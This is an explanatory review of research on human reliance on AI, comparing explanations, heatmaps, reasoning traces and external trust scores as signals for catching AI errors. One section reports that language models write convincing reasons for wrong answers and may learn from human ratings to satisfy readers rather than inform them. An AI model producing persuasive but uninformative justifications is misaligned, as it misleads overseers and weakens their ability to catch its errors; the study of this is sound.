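# Explanations versus external trust scores for deciding when to rely on an AI

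## What must a signal do to show when an AI should be relied on?

People who oversee AI systems often judge one output at a time. A radiologist whose AI system has labelled a chest scan "no tumour" has to accept that reading, look more closely before deciding, or overrule it. A programmer reviewing a code change proposed by an AI faces much the same choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be provided in a form that lets their overseers disregard, override or reverse an output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on outputs too readily.

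People can rarely tell from an output alone whether it is right, so they may be given an explanation or an external trust score to help. An explanation is anything that comes with the output to show why the system gave it or why it is right, such as a heatmap of the part of a scan that most influenced the output, a list of input features with their weights, similar past examples, written reasons, or a trace of the model's reasoning steps. The person reads it and judges whether the output is right. An external trust score is a number or a set of possible answers that indicates how likely a particular output is to be right. Producing it requires data or a judge outside the model. The score gives the person no argument to follow, so they need to know how much weight it deserves.

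### Reliance and its errors

Reliance is a behaviour, whether a person accepts or overrides an AI's output, while trust is an attitude. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* because a person short of time may rely on a system without trusting it. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance means rejecting right ones.

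Researchers count these errors in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the plain count just given, ten counted only cases in which the AI's advice contradicted the person's first answer, and two asked whether the AI's influence had done good or harm. Suppose a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it. The plain count records this as overreliance, but the count based on disagreement leaves it out because the advice matched the first answer. Overreliance rates from experiments that use different counts may therefore not be comparable.

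The larger goal is complementary performance, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. (Schoeffer and colleagues set a lower bar and compare the team only with the AI.) Teams have struggled to reach it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On a standardised scale, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, and worse than the better of the two partners by 0.23, a small one. The systems in those experiments are old by now, but the results show that a team can outperform people alone and still do worse than the better partner, so "the AI helped people" and "the people helped the AI" need separate evidence.

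### Informing and persuading

Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an AI is right on seven cases out of ten and a person accepts its answer in seven. If the person accepts the seven right answers and corrects the other three, the final accuracy is 100%. If the person instead overrides three right answers, it is 40%. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes from which answers the person accepts.

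A reassuring explanation or score is informative only if it appears more often with right outputs than with wrong ones, and a warning must appear more often with wrong outputs. If an AI is right in 85% of cases, the odds that an output is right start at 850 to 150. Seeing the signal multiplies those odds by the ratio of its frequency among right outputs to its frequency among wrong ones. If a fluent paragraph of reasons accompanies both equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Readers who still become more willing to accept the output have been persuaded without learning anything about whether it is right. They will reject fewer right outputs but accept more wrong ones.

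Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, has separate measures for these two effects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for errors in AI outputs: sensitivity is how well they detect errors, and response bias is how ready they are to report one on given evidence. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to taking advice. Let *h* be the rate at which people follow right advice and *f* the rate at which they follow wrong advice, and let *z* convert a rate into a position on the normal curve. Then

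d′ = z(h) − z(f)  and  c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)].

An informative signal that people can use raises d′, their ability to tell right advice from wrong, whereas a signal that is only persuasive lowers c, their reluctance to take advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted their first judgment, people took its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0.4 and c about 0.6, which means people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly preferred their own first answer. The AI contradicted people in about 34 of every 100 cases and was right in about 21 of those. People finished with the right answer in 17 or 18 of the 34. They would have had 21 by always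 taking the advice, but then they would have added nothing to the AI. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy just by persuading people to defer more often, without helping them tell right advice from wrong. To distinguish these effects, experimenters have to look at right and wrong outputs separately.

An account of how an answer was checked can also bias reviewers towards rejecting it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models review restaurant recommendations. They varied the detail in the account of checking steps that came with each recommendation, but kept the evidence for and against it the same. The models caught more than 99% of the planted errors with or without an account, which left hardly any room for improvement. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations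 to rejecting 96%. The study did not test whether people would react the same way.

### What a useful signal is worth

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 850 right. A signal flags 200 cases, including 100 of the 150 the AI got wrong. A reviewer decides the flagged cases and gets 70% of them right, while the AI's answers stand for the rest. The AI is right on 750 of the 800 unflagged cases and the reviewer on 140 of the 200 flagged ones, for a total of 890, which is 40 more than the AI alone.

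If the 200 flags fall at random instead, they catch only 30 errors. The AI is right on 680 of the cases it keeps and the reviewer is still right on 140, so the total drops to 820. The same reviewer does the same amount of work, but the team now gets 30 fewer cases right than the AI would alone.

Sending flagged cases to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on those cases. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time improves on the AI when the signal is informative, because the AI is right on only half of the flagged cases, but does worse than the AI when the flags are random, because the AI is then right on 85% of them. The two do equally well when the AI is wrong on 60 of the 200 flagged cases. The 70% is an assumption that may not hold, because cases that defeat the AI may well be hard for people too. If the reviewer were right on only 50% of the cases flagged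 by the informative signal, the total correct would fall back to 850, the same as without the signal.

The example uses the signal for routing, which means the signal determines whether the AI or a person decides each case. If the reviewer instead receives the signal as advice, the gain also depends on how much weight the reviewer gives that advice.

### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

Most scores are graded, so someone has to choose the threshold for flagging an output. In this example, the 200 flags above come from the middle setting. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of acceptable outputs that the score flags.

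| Cases flagged | Errors among them | Share of all errors caught | False-alarm rate | Right answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 27% | 1% | 875 |
| 200 | 100 | 67% | 12% | 890 |
| 400 | 130 | 87% | 32% | 860 |

Going from 200 flags to 400 catches 30 more errors but lowers the total number of correct answers, because the AI was right on 170 of the 200 added cases and the reviewer is right on only 140. A more accurate reviewer would justify flagging more cases. A false-alarm rate of 12% may also sound better than it feels in use, because right outputs are so much more common than wrong ones that half of the first 200 flagged cases are correct.

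To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a score rates a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score in the table has an AUROC of about 0.84 if cases between two neighbouring thresholds count as ties.

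Calibration is separate from ranking. A score is calibrated if outputs it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time, and likewise for other values. Suppose a score gives 95% to each of six right outputs and 90% to each of four wrong ones. It ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 93% would separate the two groups. But none of the outputs rated at 90% is right, and a reviewer who takes the score at face value will accept all four errors. A second score that gives 60% to all ten outputs is perfectly calibrated, since six in ten are right, but it is useless for deciding which ones to check.

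Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) note in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* that the usual calibration corrections rescale a model's reported confidence but leave the order of its outputs unchanged, so they do not improve ranking. For routing, the order and a well-chosen threshold are enough. Calibration matters more when a person reads the confidence score and acts on it.

### What "outside the model" means

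The word "external" covers several arrangements, which differ in where the evidence comes from, what does the judging, and who supplied the labels (the known right answers that the score is compared with).

The nearest-neighbour trust score of Jiang and colleagues compares a new case's distance to labelled examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of the nearest other class. In its basic form, the score is external to the classifier in all three respects, because the evidence is the case's position among past cases, a distance rule judges that evidence, and the labels come with the data. In practice, this separation is less clear. The labelled examples may be the classifier's own training data, and Jiang and colleagues found that the score generally works better when it measures distance in the later layers of the classifier's network.

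A conformal prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. It starts from the model's own scores, but a separate statistical procedure recalibrates them on held-out labelled cases. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts some property of the output, such as whether it is correct. Its evidence also comes from inside the model, but the probe itself is separate and trained on its own labels. The model's own confidence, whether a probability or a verbal "I'm fairly sure", does not count as an external trust score because the model supplies both the evidence and the judgment.

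A model misled by some pattern in a case may draw its confidence from the same pattern, whereas an external trust score may fail on different cases. The external score can still mislead if, for example, it relies on labels from one hospital's patients that fit another hospital's patients badly (a distribution shift). With an explanation, the reader has to judge evidence that usually comes from the model itself, mostly without labels to check it against.

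### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

Counting accepted errors has a weakness as a measure of reliance. A person who accepts a wrong output may have made a sensible bet, if the AI is nearly always right on cases of that sort. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, judge the decision by what an ideal decision-maker could have known at the time. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own, and then compare four average payoffs:

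- R₀, the baseline: the better of always following the AI and always following the human.
- R, the benchmark: what an ideal decision-maker would earn by choosing between the two recommendations case by case.
- Rᵐ: what the ideal decision-maker would earn if held to the real person's reliance level.
- B: what the real person earned.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining human and AI judgment can add. Reliance loss, (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀), is the share of that gain lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀), is the share lost by following it on the wrong cases.

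In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer and an AI always disagree, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right in 50 of the 60 cases of one recognisable type, and in 10 of the other 40. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers. Following it only on the first type gives 50 + 30 = 80, at a reliance level of 60%. A reviewer who also accepts the AI's answer 60 times but cannot tell the types apart can expect 52 right answers. This reviewer's reliance loss is zero, but the discrimination loss is 28/20 = 1.4, because the reviewer falls 28 answers short of the best result, which is only 20 better than always following the AI. A second reviewer recognises the types but accepts too often, following the AI on all 60 cases of the first type and on 20 spread evenly over the second. That gives 70 right answers and a reliance loss of 0.5. The first reviewer therefore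 gets 18 fewer answers right than the second, despite accepting the AI's answer at the ideal rate.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little, and nearly all the shortfall was discrimination loss. The main analysis used an upper-bound estimate of the benchmark, which would tend to exaggerate the shortfall, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions. In a second dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from using their answers as well, so no signal could have produced much complementary performance.

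In this framework, an explanation or score computed from the case and the AI's output cannot improve the choices of the ideal decision-maker, who already sees both and knows how often the AI is right in such circumstances. Real reviewers lack that knowledge, and an explanation or score is useful to them to the extent that it provides that knowledge. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should convey how the AI's recommendations relate to the truth, whereas common methods describe only how the AI reached them.

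## Do explanations of a classifier's prediction help people catch its errors?

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as scans with and without a tumour. Most explanations of its predictions show which parts of the case influenced the output, or which earlier cases were similar.

### How the explanations work

Additive feature weights divide a prediction among the features of the case. If φ₀ is the model's average output and φᵢ is the weight of feature *i*, then the prediction for a case *x* with *n* features is

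f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ.

Suppose a lender's model puts the chance of default at 20% for the average applicant and at 55% for one with missed payments, high debt and a good income. In this model, missed payments alone add 20 points. High debt alone adds nothing, but it adds 20 points for applicants who have also missed payments. A good income subtracts 5 points. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, averages each feature's effect over every order in which the features could enter the calculation, so missed payments and debt each get half of the 20 points they produce together. The explanation is 20 + 30 + 10 − 5 = 55. Two applicants with these same features would get the same explanation even if one repaid the loan and the other defaulted.

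LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a review, and records how the classifier's prediction changes. It then fits a simple linear model to those results and uses the linear model's weights as the explanation. For text, interfaces usually highlight the words with the largest weights.

Heatmaps show which regions of an image influenced a prediction. An early technique covers one patch of the image at a time with a grey square and measures how much the predicted probability changes. Grad-CAM, now the most common method in research, uses the network's internal layers. Each layer holds a set of grids, and each grid responds to some visual pattern in different parts of the image. Grad-CAM calculates how sensitive the predicted class's score is to each grid, sums the grids weighted by those sensitivities, and keeps the positive values.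 The result, stretched over the original image, marks in bright colours the regions that pushed the model towards its answer. It doesn't show how the model interpreted those regions.

Example-based explanations show labelled cases, often the training images closest to the new one in the network's internal representation. The user compares them with the new case and decides whether it belongs to the same class.

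### A bad reason or a cheap check

An explanation could expose an error by showing that the model had a bad reason for its answer. If a lung cancer classifier's heatmap highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to doubt the prediction. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning it accurately represents how the model reached its output. A heatmap that highlighted the lung when the model had really used the mark would hide the problem. The coefficients of a simple linear model are faithful by construction, but LIME and SHAP only approximate the models they explain.

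Even a faithful explanation can mislead about a single case. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. A classifier that labels the review "positive" and highlights the praise has given a credible reason for a wrong answer. A model can also reach a right answer for a bad reason. A reader who rejects the output because of that reason loses a correct answer, and one who only becomes suspicious still has to solve the case from scratch.

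Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve single decisions when they make the answer easy to check, and that faithfulness matters much less. In their maze example, someone deciding whether there is a way out would normally have to search for one, but with a highlighted path they only have to trace it and look for walls. How the AI found the path makes no difference. Such checks can make even a poor AI useful. In Fok and Weld's arithmetic, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the explanation always reveals whether the AI is right, the person accepts its correct answers and solves the rest, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

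Many explanations can confirm a prediction but can't refute it. If an AI predicts that a maze has a way out and shows a path that runs through a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have a way out. Explanations in the same format can also differ in whether they can confirm a prediction. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia can confirm where Einstein was born, while a highlighted sentence in a film review cannot confirm that the reviewer liked the film. For some tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, no explanation could provide a check, because the answer depends on future events.

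To test the idea, Fok and Weld listed 29 combinations of study and task. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of them, and those were the only five where explanations clearly produced complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In three others the team also did better than either alone, but it did so even with just the AI's answer and confidence. The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were public, so experiments that directly vary how hard it is to check are better evidence.

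### When the AI is no better than the people

Many early experiments reported that explanations made people more accurate. As Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), the AI in those experiments was better than the people it advised, and would have done better still without them. Three of their examples:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
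|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting the fat content of food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

People could make gains like these just by deferring to the AI more often. In the hotel review task, someone who took the AI's answer on a random 65% of cases would also reach about 75% accuracy, even if they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When the person and the AI are equally accurate, accepting its answers at random gains nothing, so any improvement has to come from accepting the right ones.

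Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the logic questions.

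The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and ended up with about 100 in each condition. For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation of either the AI's top answer or its top two. An "adaptive" version explained the top answer when the AI was confident and both when it was not. LIME generated the highlights for the reviews, and one extra group saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the logic questions, so a researcher wrote short arguments based on a test preparation book. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, and copying the AI was not enough to earn the bonuses for high scores on the reviews.

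On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights for its top answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, every human-AI team was more accurate than people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence. This was true even of the hand-picked phrases, which participants rated as more useful than the automatic ones.

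On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's top answer made participants more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation instead improved performance on the AI's errors by 5%. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

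The highlights could help only a little. People took about 17 seconds to judge a review, and a few highlighted words were no substitute for reading it. The confidence figure was also unusually informative, since seven of the AI's eight errors in each set of reviews were in the half of cases where it was less confident. Bansal and colleagues analysed written comments from 409 participants, and only 17 described using an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. The adaptive explanations made people agree less with the AI when it was unsure, but did not significantly improve final accuracy.

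All this describes crowd workers on short text tasks. People who do a job every day might get more out of an explanation.

### Heatmaps in a factory and on chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland looked for defects in 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. In the second, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Everyone saw the AI's score for each image, from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 flagged a possible problem. In each experiment, one group also saw a heatmap of where the problem might be.

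The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on images with a problem and accuracy on images without one. It gives the few defective boards as much weight as the many sound ones. The last two rows of the table show the signal detection measures from the previous section, calculated from the published averages. These measures count all agreement with the AI, including cases where the person would have given the same answer alone.

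| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Right outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| d′ (telling right from wrong) | 2.61 | 4.06 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
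| c (reluctance to accept) | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.45 |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more right outputs and overruled more wrong ones, as explanations are supposed to help people do, so d′ rose sharply while c hardly moved. These averages imply that workers made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards with the score alone and about three with the heatmap, compared with five for the AI. The share of defects they found rose from 82% to 93%, and nearly three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI.

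The radiologists' result is closer to what Bansal and colleagues saw. With heatmaps, radiologists accepted more of the AI's right outputs but overruled fewer of its wrong ones, and most of the change was in c. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions both with the score alone and with the heatmap, so the gain came entirely from the healthy scans. The figures imply that they reported a lesion in about 32% of healthy scans with the score alone and 23% with the heatmap, while the AI did so in 7%. Radiologists with heatmaps were right on about 79% of all scans and the AI on 90%. They beat the AI only on the balanced measure, which makes sense to use here because missing a lesion is worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan.

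The AI made only five errors in each experiment, so the figures for wrong outputs come from just five images each. The radiologists' drop of seven points could easily be due to the particular scans used. The factory result covers only one of many possible inspection tasks, but the rise there was larger, and the workers also improved on correct outputs.

The factory set-up made checking easy. The AI compared each board with images of faultless boards, and the heatmap coloured the places that differed most. Both groups also had a picture of a faultless board on the screen. A worker who saw a coloured patch could compare that component with its counterpart and easily see whether it was missing or reversed, or whether the patch was just dust or a reflection. Workers took about five seconds per board with or without the heatmap. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained people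 online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the factory workers' 7.7, which suggests that the check required little expertise. With an X-ray, a radiologist who knows where to look must still decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

### When checking costs less than solving

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort it took to check the AI's answer. They treat overreliance as a choice. People can accept the AI's answer, solve the problem themselves or use the explanation to check the answer, and they tend to pick the option that gives them the most benefit for the effort.

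A hypothetical example shows why the difficulty of the task matters. Suppose a person earns 10 cents for a right answer and the AI is right 80% of the time, so accepting its answer without checking earns 8 cents on average. Solving an easy maze takes effort worth 1 cent, which leaves 9 cents. If the AI explains its answer by highlighting a path, checking that path takes effort worth half a cent, and one time in five the person must then solve the maze as well, which leaves 9.3 cents on average. Both options are better than accepting the answer unchecked, so people will catch the AI's errors even without an explanation. If the maze is hard and solving it takes effort worth 6 cents, solving leaves only 4 cents, and accepting the answer is better. Checking a highlighted path leaves 10 − 0.5 − 1.2 = 8.3 cents, slightly more than accepting, so the explanation changes whether a sensible person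 checks the AI's answer only when the maze is hard.

In the first of five experiments, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in the pilot studies. Half the participants also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

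The drawn path made no difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes, but in the large ones it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the medium mazes too, so an explanation apparently has to save considerable effort to reduce overreliance. In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, as a path on the maze is easier to check than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Higher pay for right answers also reduced overreliance. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for hard mazes.

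The researchers drew the paths themselves and made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people use an easy check when they have one, and it supports Fok and Weld's argument. It provides little evidence of how often LIME or Grad-CAM offers such a check. It could also explain the results on the beer reviews, where reading the text already took little effort and the highlights didn't reduce that effort much.

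### Where heatmaps help

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of how heatmaps, also called saliency maps, affect people's performance. Of the 47 that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% reported that heatmaps improved performance, 30% that they worsened it, and 70% that they had no effect. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different conditions. The review included studies with small samples and studies without statistical tests, so these totals are a rough guide at best, and the differences between tasks are more informative.

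Explanations helped most consistently when people were looking for flaws in the model itself, such as using the background or a caption to classify an image. A faithful heatmap can expose such a flaw directly because it shows which parts of the image the model used. Even so, in two of these studies, participants who saw heatmaps did not fully reject the biased models. Heatmaps helped people notice that a model used an irrelevant feature, but not that its training labels were wrong.

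Heatmaps seldom helped when people had to classify the image themselves. They seldom helped with everyday objects, which people recognise without help, or with similar bird species, which untrained people cannot tell apart even when they know where to look. Medical experts usually did no better with heatmaps, and specialists searching sonar images for mines did no better either. In one medical study, heatmaps led experts to see disease in images that showed none.

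Müller also found that the effect of heatmaps depends on the task and on whether the AI is right. Heatmaps helped people assess the model mostly when its prediction was wrong, but helped people classify images only when the prediction was right. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists fit the second pattern, but their factory workers are an exception. Müller's search, in February 2024, came too early to include either group.

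Part of the reason may be that heatmaps for right and wrong answers often look alike. If a model confuses two species of fox, its heatmap will highlight the fox whether the answer is right or wrong. By contrast, a path drawn through a wall in a maze only comes with a wrong answer, and a worker who sees a coloured patch over a circuit board component with no defect can tell that the alarm was false.

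Whether heatmaps help depends more on the task than on the user's expertise or the method that produces the heatmap. Untrained people gained from the factory heatmaps, while many medical experts gained nothing from theirs, and Müller found that method-related factors had surprisingly little effect. Heatmaps are useful when the hard part is finding the right place and a person can quickly judge what is there. Inspecting a circuit board is like that, and to a degree so is chess. One type of heatmap helped experienced chess players choose their moves, but two other types made them worse, so a suitable task doesn't guarantee that a heatmap will help.

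### When the explanation itself is wrong

The experiments so far mostly test whether people can use an explanation that fits the AI's answer, but some explanations don't fit. For example, a system that retrieves similar images may answer "Nashville warbler" and show three birds of other species, whether or not the answer is right.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested how 136 people respond when an AI's explanation doesn't match its answer. Participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and an explanation, which was either three similar images or a written description. The AI was right on six birds and wrong on the other six. In each group of six, the explanation matched the AI's answer for three birds and didn't for the other three. The researchers used a quiz beforehand to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts.

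Example images that matched a wrong answer were persuasive, even to experts. When the AI contradicted experts who had identified a bird correctly, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the images didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if the images did. Three consistent pictures of the wrong bird apparently made the AI's answer look well supported. The written descriptions did not have this effect on experts.

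When the AI was right, mismatched examples did harm because people took them as a reason to reject its answer. Non-experts identified only about 8% of the birds by themselves, 49% with matching examples, and 37% with mismatched ones. The AI alone was right on 50%. Non-experts had little knowledge to check the AI's answer against, so the best they could do was follow it. Experts could compare the pictures with what they knew, and they did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone.

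Spitzer and colleagues showed mismatches equally often with right and wrong answers, so a mismatch in their experiment gave no information about whether the AI was right. People reacted to mismatches anyway, which prevented some misidentifications and caused others. In ordinary use, neighbours from the wrong class may appear more often when the prediction is wrong. A mismatch would then be a real warning, but a reader who sees three pictures at a time can't tell how strong it is.

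## Do a language model's written explanations help readers catch its errors?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons for their answers even when the user doesn't ask for them. Those reasons may include a calculation or a factual claim that could make an error obvious. But a reader who can't follow the calculation or check the claim can judge the answer only by the style of the text.

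### What readers see besides the answer

A reasoning trace is the text a model generates on its way to an answer. It can be long and include false starts and revisions. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what look like summaries of the traces instead. A model can also write an explanation after it has an answer. This can be one-sided, with arguments only for the answer, or two-sided, with arguments for and against it. An answer may also come with sources, which are links to or passages from documents the model did not write.

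Sun explains in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that even a readable and persuasive explanation may not be faithful, so a trace may not show how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a record of that process. As with the maze paths, this matters less to someone who only wants to check the answer. Accordingly, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) use "explanation" for details that support an answer, without assuming anything about how the model produced it.

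### Why wrong answers come with good reasons

A model generates text to fit what came before, so reasons it writes after a wrong answer tend to support that answer. To prepare an experiment, Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and each time it wrote a paragraph supporting that answer. Only three of the 12 paragraphs contradicted themselves. One said that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

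Training may make the problem worse. Developers tune models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Palod and colleagues suspect that models therefore learn to write explanations that satisfy readers even when the answer is wrong. Small mistakes, such as one wrong sign in a derivation, are also hard to notice without checking the step where they occur.

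### Traces, summaries and arguments

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each of five groups, to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems, four of which it had got wrong. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, so most participants could follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each also saw one type of explanation: R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

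The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages. d′ measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and c measures their reluctance to accept an answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
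| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| One-sided case | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided case | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The one-sided case raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by 4, so their overall accuracy still rose. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by a similar amount and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The two-sided case led to the same overall accuracy as the traces, but it improved judgments of right and wrong answers by about 7 points each.

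Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided cases are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided case made people better at telling right answers from wrong. Their figures don't support this well. People who saw traces had the highest d′, which measures that ability, and people who saw summaries did better on both right and wrong answers than those who saw only the answer. The paper defines "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone and lower with every kind of explanation, between 40.9% and 43.9%.

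The sample is also too small to rank the explanations. Each percentage for right or wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments. Even if those judgments were independent, two groups would have to differ by 13 or 14 points for chance to be an unlikely cause. The gains on right answers from traces and one-sided cases are about that large, but none of the differences on wrong answers are. The difference needed is probably larger, because each participant made eight judgments and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The two-sided case may well help people catch errors, but this experiment doesn't show that it does.

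Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided cases but only 57% of the traces, although only the traces came from the process that produced the answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they called the trace helpful and 36% of the time when they didn't. The published figures imply that the answer was wrong in about 45% of the cases where they called the trace helpful and 56% of those where they didn't. A helpful-looking trace therefore multiplied the odds that the answer was right by only about 1.2, far too little to justify such a large difference in acceptance. However, people gave these ratings after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

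One weakness of the two-sided case is that the model must find objections even to a right answer. In one of the paper's examples, the AI solves an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer are mostly slips it could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. Readers have to notice that the solution contains none of them. Among people who said they already knew how to solve a problem, accuracy was 80% with the answer alone and 62% with the two-sided case. That comparison comes from a small part of the data, but it raises the possibility that objections unsettle people who could have managed without them.

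### A balanced measure of verifiability

A reader who accepts every answer is as accurate as the AI, however bad its explanations are. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, called error verifiability, that removes the advantage of accepting every answer. It measures how well a justification lets a rater, either a person or another AI, judge whether the answer is correct.

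The rater's verdict on the answer alone sorts the cases into four groups, or cells. The AI's answer is either right or wrong, and the rater either accepted or rejected it before seeing any justification. The next step is to find how often raters judge correctly in each cell when they do see the justification. If v₁ to v₄ are those four rates, the balanced score is their plain average:

v_bal = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

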